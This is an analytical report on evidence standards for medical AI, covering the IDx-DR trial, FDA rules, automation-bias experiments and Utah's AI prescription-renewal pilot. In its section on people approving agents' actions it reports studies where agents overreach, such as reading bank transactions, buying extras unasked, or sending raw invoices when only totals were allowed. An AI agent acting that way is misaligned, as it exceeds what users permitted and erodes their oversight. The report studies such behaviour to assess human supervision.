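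In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten US primary care sites. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from the results until the data were final. The clinic staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours' training.

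Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. This reference standard is stricter than an ordinary doctor's opinion. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified using the same grading scale.

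The researchers had agreed with the FDA on thresholds for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears.

| Measure | Mark set in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software detected 173 of 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. The reported specificity is a little higher than 556/621 because the researchers corrected for recruiting extra high-risk patients partway through the study.

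The 85% mark was less demanding than it looks, because the formal statistical test only required the researchers to rule out both a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The observed sensitivity was above 85%, but with only 198 affected patients, the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 82%. An approver who wanted to be confident that the true sensitivity was at least 85% would have needed a larger trial or a better result.

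Testing in real clinics also mattered, because the software detected a smaller share of cases there. An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to novices taking the photographs and partly to the stricter reference standard.

### Photographs the software could not use

IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph before it looks for disease. If three attempts failed, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times. Of the 852 patients with a reference grade, 33 still had no result, and ten of those had the disease.

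The main figures exclude these patients, so the software's performance in practice depends on what a clinic does with them. If the clinic sends them home and the ten cases go unnoticed, sensitivity falls to 83%, below the 85% mark. If it refers all 33 to a specialist, sensitivity rises to 88%, above the mark, but specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3% on the uncorrected counts.

Another 40 patients had no complete reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity would then have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%. These results would still pass the formal test, but sensitivity would be below the 85% mark.

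### Why both marks had to be met

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 200 have the disease. One system has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. These average 84%, slightly above the average of the FDA's two marks, and the system is right about 924 people. A second system just reaches both marks and is right about 830. But the first system misses 60 people with the disease, while the second misses 30. A program that classified everyone as healthy would be right about 800 people and miss all 200 who have the disease.

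The two kinds of error also get different amounts of oversight. Everyone with a positive result goes to a specialist, who can recognise a false alarm before treating anyone. Nobody reviews the photographs of patients with negative results, who may not be checked again until the next annual screening. In the residual-error formula, the review share is 100% for positive results and zero for negative ones. Only the software's sensitivity protects the patients it clears. The specificity mark mostly saves specialists' time and spares patients needless worry and travel.

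The FDA limited the approval to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software checks only for diabetic retinopathy. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR flagged only five of them. A specialist examining the whole eye might have noticed the other six, so a clinic that treats the software as a full eye examination would be relying on an ability nobody tested.

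Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, dispute that IDx-DR is fully autonomous, because staff take the pictures and doctors act on the results. They note that the FDA required a training programme for users.

### Software that helps a doctor

Vara, a German company that makes software for breast screening, distinguishes two kinds of assistive tool. Detection aids mark a region for the radiologist, and diagnosis aids also rate how suspicious it is. The FDA cleared a detection aid for chest X-rays in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

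The natural test for such a tool is to have doctors read the same images with and without it. A tool could pass that test and still be unfit to work alone, as in an invented example with 1,000 scans, 100 of them with cancer.

| Reader | Cancers found, of 100 | Healthy people recalled, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 80 | 90 |
| Radiologists with the software | 90 | 95 |
| Software alone | 50 | 300 |

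The software finds only 50 of the 100 cancers, but 15 of those are among the 20 that the radiologists missed. The radiologists accept ten of those 15 marks and dismiss nearly all the false ones. With the software's help, they find ten more cancers in exchange for five more recalls, which many screening programmes would welcome. Without a radiologist, the software would miss 50 cancers and recall a third of the healthy people.

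Even an accurate tool adds nothing to radiologists' reading if it misses the same cancers they do. A good result in a study also doesn't guarantee a good result in a hospital. Gerke and colleagues cite research on mammography software whose use US public insurers had encouraged with extra payments. Doctors who used it performed no better than before, and in some ways worse. A company that wants to remove the doctor therefore needs a new trial of the software alone, no matter how well doctors performed with it.

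### When review removes the need for approval

Some software that advises doctors never has to face the FDA's tests. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain clinical decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions, and, as the law firm Frier Levitt explains, it must meet all of them:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
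- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations.

A program that suggests a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and kidney function can qualify for the exemption if it shows the doctor the guideline and the figures it used. Its maker then does not have to show the FDA that it is accurate. If the program hides that information, it is regulated as a device. A program that reads retinal photographs is a device no matter how well its results are explained, because it fails the first condition. Software for patients generally stays regulated too, since the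 exemption covers only advice to professionals.

Here, the possibility that a doctor will review the software's advice replaces the approver, which goes further than any substitution in the earlier cases. US nuclear regulators want a timed demonstration before a plant may rely on a worker, but Congress asked only that the doctor be able to review the basis for the advice.

How much this matters in practice depends on the FDA's guidance. In September 2022 the agency read the conditions strictly, treating software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation, scored a patient's risk of a particular disease, or advised on urgent decisions. One reason was that doctors might defer to such software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced that guidance in January. The agency now says it will generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation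 when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

Observers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changed. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes a significant relaxation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds useful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without first asking for public comment.

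Critics of the 2022 guidance thought it made the exemption too narrow. According to Medmarc, Senator Bill Cassidy said in 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Act. Their case is reasonable, because a textbook needs no FDA approval and a doctor who can see the software's reasoning can reject it. A rule against single recommendations may also make software worse if developers respond by adding inferior options.

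The argument that the exemption is too wide starts with the fact that a doctor who can review a recommendation may not do so. A doctor with a full waiting room may never open the guideline. She may also have reasons to go along with advice she doubts. Gerke and colleagues imagine a regulator that approves software because doctors can always overrule it, but the insurer pays only for what the software recommends, so they rarely do. Some reasoning is also hard to check even when it is visible. A doctor can compare a dose with a published table, but she can't tell from a list of the 40 factors behind a prediction whether the software weighed them correctly.

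The second case seems stronger for complicated models than for simple ones. Data on how often doctors reject wrong advice from exempt software would help settle the question, but the exemption does not require makers to collect it.

### Newer autonomous products

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trials behind AEYE-DS, a competitor to IDx-DR that needs only one photograph of each eye. Several of the researchers work for its manufacturer. The study goals were a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 87%, which allowed more missed disease but fewer false alarms than the goals for IDx-DR.

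With a desktop camera, AEYE-DS achieved 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and both confidence intervals were entirely above the goals. With a handheld camera, it achieved sensitivities of 92% and 93% and specificities of 94% and 89% in two studies. Those results also beat the goals, but with less certainty, because the intervals in the second handheld study extended down to 80% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. More than 99% of patients in the main study got a usable result. The 317 people in the first handheld study had also taken part in the desktop study, so the "over 1,200 patients" in the paper's title were actually about 880 people.

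Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that AEYE-DS outperforms IDx-DR, but the trials can't establish that. About 12% of patients in their desktop study had the disease, compared with 24% in the IDx-DR trial, and the mix of mild and severe cases may have differed.

Changing the camera can matter as much as changing the software. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company behind IDx-DR tested an updated version with a cheaper handheld camera, which took one lower-contrast image per eye and covered less of the retina. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that this version had 81% sensitivity and 82% specificity, both below the thresholds IDx-DR had to meet in 2017. They also say that the first two autonomous systems, though approved for use without a doctor, account for less than 0.1% of US screenings for diabetic retinopathy.

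In September 2026 Vara obtained European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The software may do this only for examinations it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Since around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, even this limited use could save radiologists a lot of work.

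In its account of the certification, Vara gives no minimum sensitivity or specificity. It stresses a monitoring system that tracks each clinic's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the clinic to full human reading if these move outside set limits. Some of those signals, such as a new mammography machine, can prompt action before any patient is harmed, but a fall in the detection rate appears only after the clinic has missed cancers. If a clinic normally finds six cancers a month and the software begins to miss one in six, it would take about two years of data to distinguish the drop clearly from chance. The monitoring is useful, but it could not make up for a weak trial.

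### The FDA and generative AI

IDx-DR has three possible outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or image not good enough. A system that writes reports or talks with patients has no such short list of outputs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, raises the question of how to evaluate such systems. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence.

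The FDA's discussion paper sorts software functions along two scales. The first runs from giving general information to directing someone to act, then acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting alone. The second measures the harm if the output is wrong. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives some of the agency's examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts a clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though the patient decides, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the ranking.

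The FDA is considering an approach to evidence modelled on how doctors qualify, based partly on proposals to license clinical AI. A device would first take benchmark tests. Innolitics lists ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could run the software on past cases, record its answers in a working clinic without showing them to anyone, or conduct a full prospective trial. The FDA would test the finished product, not the underlying model alone. The agency's reason for borrowing from medical training is that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

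The FDA has not set pass marks for any of this, or decided whether a device would have to pass in every relevant area. That decision matters as much here as it did for IDx-DR, because if scores were averaged, a system that got children's doses wrong could still pass by explaining illnesses clearly.

In the paper, the FDA also asks about a more direct substitution, in which it would accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would gain business from this change, strongly favours it, arguing that trials test one version at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has made similar offers before and has been reluctant to follow through.

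Whether this trade makes sense depends on what happens to patients before monitoring finds a problem. Suppose an eye-screening system passes a small trial but detects only 75% of cases, rather than the 87% its maker reported. After 1,000 people with the disease have used it, it will have missed 120 more cases than expected. If clinicians have been rereading a sample of the negative results, they may notice the problem, and the clinic can call patients back while treatment still helps. Recall can't correct the errors of a system that starts stroke treatment by itself, because the treatment has already begun.

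Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy may be months or years away. RAPS reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but does not want them applied to software outside the legal definition of a device. This limit would preserve the decision-support exemption.

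Companies are already taking products to the FDA ahead of the policy. Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in which a language model talks to patients under a clinician's supervision, while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether UpDoc's product counts as generative AI or is on sale yet. In 2026 the FDA also gave "breakthrough" status to software from Aidoc and Harrison.ai that drafts radiology reports. This status speeds up review but is not clearance.

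## Experiments on how often people catch a machine's errors

In the food-aid example, a caseworker who read every file had to stop 87.5% of the errors to meet the target. Recent experiments with doctors, programmers and ordinary users mostly found much lower rates. Trials in breast screening, however, show that radiologists can do better with AI than without it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with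 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the bad advice cut correct first choices by about 29 percentage points in the cases with errors. The effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

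It also cannot give a catch rate, because nobody recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did record this. In that study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. The researchers did not plant CORA's mistakes. With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

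In 48 decisions, a doctor who had started with the right answer saw a wrong one from CORA. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Doctors who thought that none of CORA's cited sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but those who saw support in at least one source kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Some doctors in the second group may have judged the sources supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. Either way, the citations were meant to help doctors check CORA's answer, but they did not reliably protect doctors from a wrong one.

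### Turning the result into a catch rate

The counts in the dermatology study are detailed enough to use in the residual-error formula. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so e is 12.5%. The doctors saw every answer, so s is 1. They ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92, so d is about 34%, and

r = 0.125 × (1 − 1 × 0.337) = 0.083, or 8.3%

Deference to CORA explains only part of the low catch rate. In 44 of the 92 decisions, the doctor's first answer was wrong too, and none of these doctors went on to find the right one. Even if no doctor had deferred, they would have caught only 48 errors, or 52%. Warning reviewers about automation bias would not help them catch the other 44, which would take more knowledge or better information.

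The doctors' final answers were wrong in 17.4% of decisions, about twice the 8.3% from the formula. The difference comes from 67 decisions in which CORA was right but the doctor's final answer was wrong. CORA alone would have been wrong in 12.5% of decisions, so the doctors' review made its answers less accurate, even though CORA made the doctors more accurate. The improvement matters to a hospital choosing between doctors with and without CORA, but the decline should worry an approver who is counting on doctors to correct CORA's errors. Exam questions probably make the software look better than it would in a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient and ask for more tests.

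### People approving an agent's actions

AI agents that do tasks such as sending emails or buying tickets often ask the user to approve a step first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

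The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 60% of the excessive ones. Some of their leniency was reasonable. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, they stopped 68%.

For another group, an AI reviewer screened the actions first. It passed eight necessary actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven excessive ones, but users still approved 46% of the excessive actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but mostly chose "ask" and then approved what the agent asked for, and 60% of the excessive actions went through.

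An action can also look harmless until the reviewer knows what led up to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request gives no sign of the problem.

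Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 requests. Half of the requests were unsafe. People who saw only a basic approval prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's instructions and a full log raised it to 68%. A display that also linked the relevant steps reached 76%, though that last gain could be due to chance. Compared with the basic prompt, the fullest display doubled the median decision time to 33 seconds and raised the share of harmless requests that people refused from 8% to 14%.

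Programmers had more time but did no better at catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an agent to write short Python functions. Some of the code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect, and participants knew that the tests covered only the basics. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

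The table applies these catch rates to the food-aid system, whose target is a residual error rate of 0.5%. The tasks are too different for the last column to be a forecast.

| Study | Reviewers | Catch rate | Residual error rate if e is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology doctors | 34% | 2.7% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | 39% | 2.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | Volunteers | 45% | 2.2% |
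| Yan, approving every action | Lay users | 60% | 1.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | Volunteers | 76% | 1.0% |

### Automation bias

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right so that the radiologists would come to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, the figures were 82% and 46%.

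The AI was simulated and was wrong 30% of the time, an error rate few clinics would accept. But later studies also found that skill at the task helps people catch errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training strongly protected radiology residents against automation bias, although it tested only 20 residents, on written cases rather than images. In the programming study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

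Explanations are a less reliable protection. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Other studies found little harm. In a randomised trial of AI help for pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations and that pathologists adopted an AI error in 0.2%. Both percentages include observations where the AI was right, so they show that harm was rare but not how many of the AI's errors the pathologists caught. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared doctors' notes with and without a chatbot's preparatory work. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests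 that doctors did not copy the chatbot's work wholesale, but it could have missed a few copied mistakes.

### Rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for, such as weapons in airport baggage, when those things are rare. Reviewers of good software are in a similar position because its errors are rare. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, so suspicion was often justified. If only one request in 100 were unsafe, equally suspicious people using the fullest display would refuse about 18 harmless requests for every unsafe one they stopped, and most would soon become less suspicious.

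The programming study provides weak evidence that attention fades quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall participants caught hidden defects about equally often before and after a visible failure. The experiment varied how recent the last failure was, but not how common failures were.

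A better system can therefore have a worse supervisor, as with the driver who relaxed after a software update. That driver had been catching nearly every error, and inattention matters less when a supervisor catches only half. If she stops paying attention altogether, the share of errors she misses doubles, so an update that cuts the software's errors by more than half still reduces the number that get past her.

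### Loss of skill

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who use AI during colonoscopies become worse without it. The software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

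The comparison was observational, and Zhou (2025) describes its weaknesses in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The patients differed between the two periods, and it is unclear whether those examined without AI in the second period were chosen at random. The study adjusted for known differences but did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The detection rate for advanced adenomas hardly changed.

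The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had it. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial with a better design then tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and their rate afterwards was not significantly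 different from their starting rate. The trial makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but it could have missed a modest decline or one limited to smaller polyps, and some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect a worse problem with agents. To judge an agent's work, a supervisor needs to understand the task and keep track of what the agent has done. But when an agent works well, the supervisor gets little practice at the task and has few reasons to follow each step. People who get frequent approval requests also learn to click through them. The supervisor is therefore least practised and least aware of the situation when a serious failure happens. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train later models on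 careless approvals.

Each step is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and reports no long-term study of people who supervise agents. The colonoscopy results cannot confirm or refute the argument, because a doctor using detection software still steers the instrument and inspects the bowel, whereas someone supervising an agent may no longer do the task at all.

### Where people and AI do better together

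MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, provides the best evidence in favour of combining people with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, assigned it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

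In a breast cancer screening trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening result and the next screening, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. AI support was no worse by the trial's standard, but the difference is too uncertain to show that it prevented interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI.

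In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every scan, and the AI concentrated second readings on the risky ones. The trial compared the results of this arrangement with those of two radiologists in real screening, where cancer is rare. It did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. An approver can take the trial as good evidence for this arrangement, but not for letting one radiologist make up for an AI that has failed a test on its own.

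*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. Combining the two also tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The dermatology study fits this pattern, since CORA was more accurate than the doctors and their combined accuracy fell in between.

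Newer medical trials partly support these findings. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors saw an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. In both cases they did better than doctors using conventional resources, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

### Attempts to make reviewers better

The EDPS suggests planting errors to keep operators alert, and planted errors can also show how many errors reviewers catch. Most of the experiments above used them to measure people's performance, so they do not show whether planting errors routinely improves reviewers' work. To test that, researchers would have to give planted errors to some reviewers and not others, then compare how many real errors each group caught. Halfway through the programming study, participants saw how their finished code had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose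 from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise, as there was no group without feedback, but telling reviewers what they missed looks promising.

Requiring people to make an independent judgement first is not enough to stop them from accepting a machine's errors. All the dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, but in the cases CORA got wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. They might have abandoned more if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study did not test this.

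A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different things. Participants in Yan's study let through 40% of the excessive actions. If two such people both had to approve each action and their mistakes were unrelated, 16% of the excessive actions would get through. Calculating action by action gives about 20%, because some mistakes were shared, such as the call to the airport that nearly everyone approved. Requiring two approvals would also block more of the actions the user wanted.

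*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the AI scored above a threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement worked better than two radiologists alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI was no worse than two radiologists at finding cancers.

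Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a clearer screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotating supervisors and regular practice of the underlying task, but did not test these measures.

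### Experts in real work

Wrong advice misleads experts too, though less often than beginners, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. It held for doctors reading text and radiologists reading images, and even very experienced radiologists were right less often when the suggestion was wrong. Confidence is also likely to remain a poor guide to what people know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies and found almost no correlation between how people rated their knowledge of AI and how they scored on tests of it.

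The catch rates in these experiments may not carry over to experts at work. They can look up records, consult colleagues and take longer over a serious case, and they are accountable for the result. But they also have quotas and may review thousands of correct decisions between errors. A 20-minute session cannot measure how many errors a reviewer will catch after six months.

An approver also cannot rely on a standard examination for supervisors, because Verí found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise an agent, such as limiting its permissions, recognising when its plan no longer fits and checking that it did what it reported. He proposes a conjunctive rule for such a test. The food-aid agency would need to measure the caseworkers' catch rate on its own files, with errors about as rare as they will be in use, and measure it again after some months of routine work.

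## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software decides whether to renew a patient's prescription. The software's maker, Doctronic, runs an online service where people can consult an AI system or pay to see a doctor by video. At first, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, doctors later check each renewal after it is sent, and eventually they check only a sample. Supporters of substitution recommend this sequence, in which supervised use produces the evidence for reducing supervision. How well it protects patients depends on how much evidence the state requires at each step.

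### What Utah waived

Utah law allows a state office to suspend a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

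Authorising a prescription renewal normally requires a licence, but the state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises renewals. It also agreed not to discipline the doctor listed as the prescriber merely for being listed, as long as that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who has not read it. The software must meet most of the duties of a telehealth provider, but it need not keep a medical record for the patient to consult.

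The waiver covers only the Division's enforcement. Doctronic must still obey privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws, and an injured patient can still sue. Federal law still applies because a state cannot waive it. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

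The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose, and the list of about 190 medicines it can renew includes no controlled substances. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software then checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a prescription data network, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It must refer the case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

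Utah treated these limits as fixed. It relied on doctors to review renewals while Doctronic gathered evidence that the software could judge them well, instead of requiring that evidence beforehand. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors, and treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term medicine is still suitable.

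### Moving between phases

Schedule B of the agreement, which contains Doctronic's safety plan, sets out the phases:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three:** doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In the residual-error formula, the review share is 100% in phase one and zero after that. Review in phase two is an audit, though a prompt one could still prevent some harm. If a doctor spots a mistake the next day, they can phone the patient, who may have taken only one or two tablets.

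Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing score for any measure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the terms. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the trial could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately, and the office must approve the move from phase one to phase two.

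A later agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, does set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the software on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%, which allows at most nine. Monthly random sampling follows.

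Legion's software is not allowed to renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must escalate immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. These automatic escalations, known as hard stops, matter because an agreement rate gives every error the same weight, however serious. Software that reviewed 250 patients and failed to escalate four who were suicidal could still score 98.4%. The state's summary does not include a separate minimum rate for detecting such patients.

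### What 250 cases can show

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 250 cases is 0.988 to the power of 250, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this upper limit.

A rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If the next 1,000 cases also had no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate would fall to 0.24%, or 24 errors in 10,000.

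Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 cases, so a good record on cholesterol tablets cannot make up for a lack of evidence on blood thinners. By the same calculation, if only ten of the original 250 cases had involved blood thinners, finding no serious errors in those ten would have been compatible with a serious error rate of about 26%.

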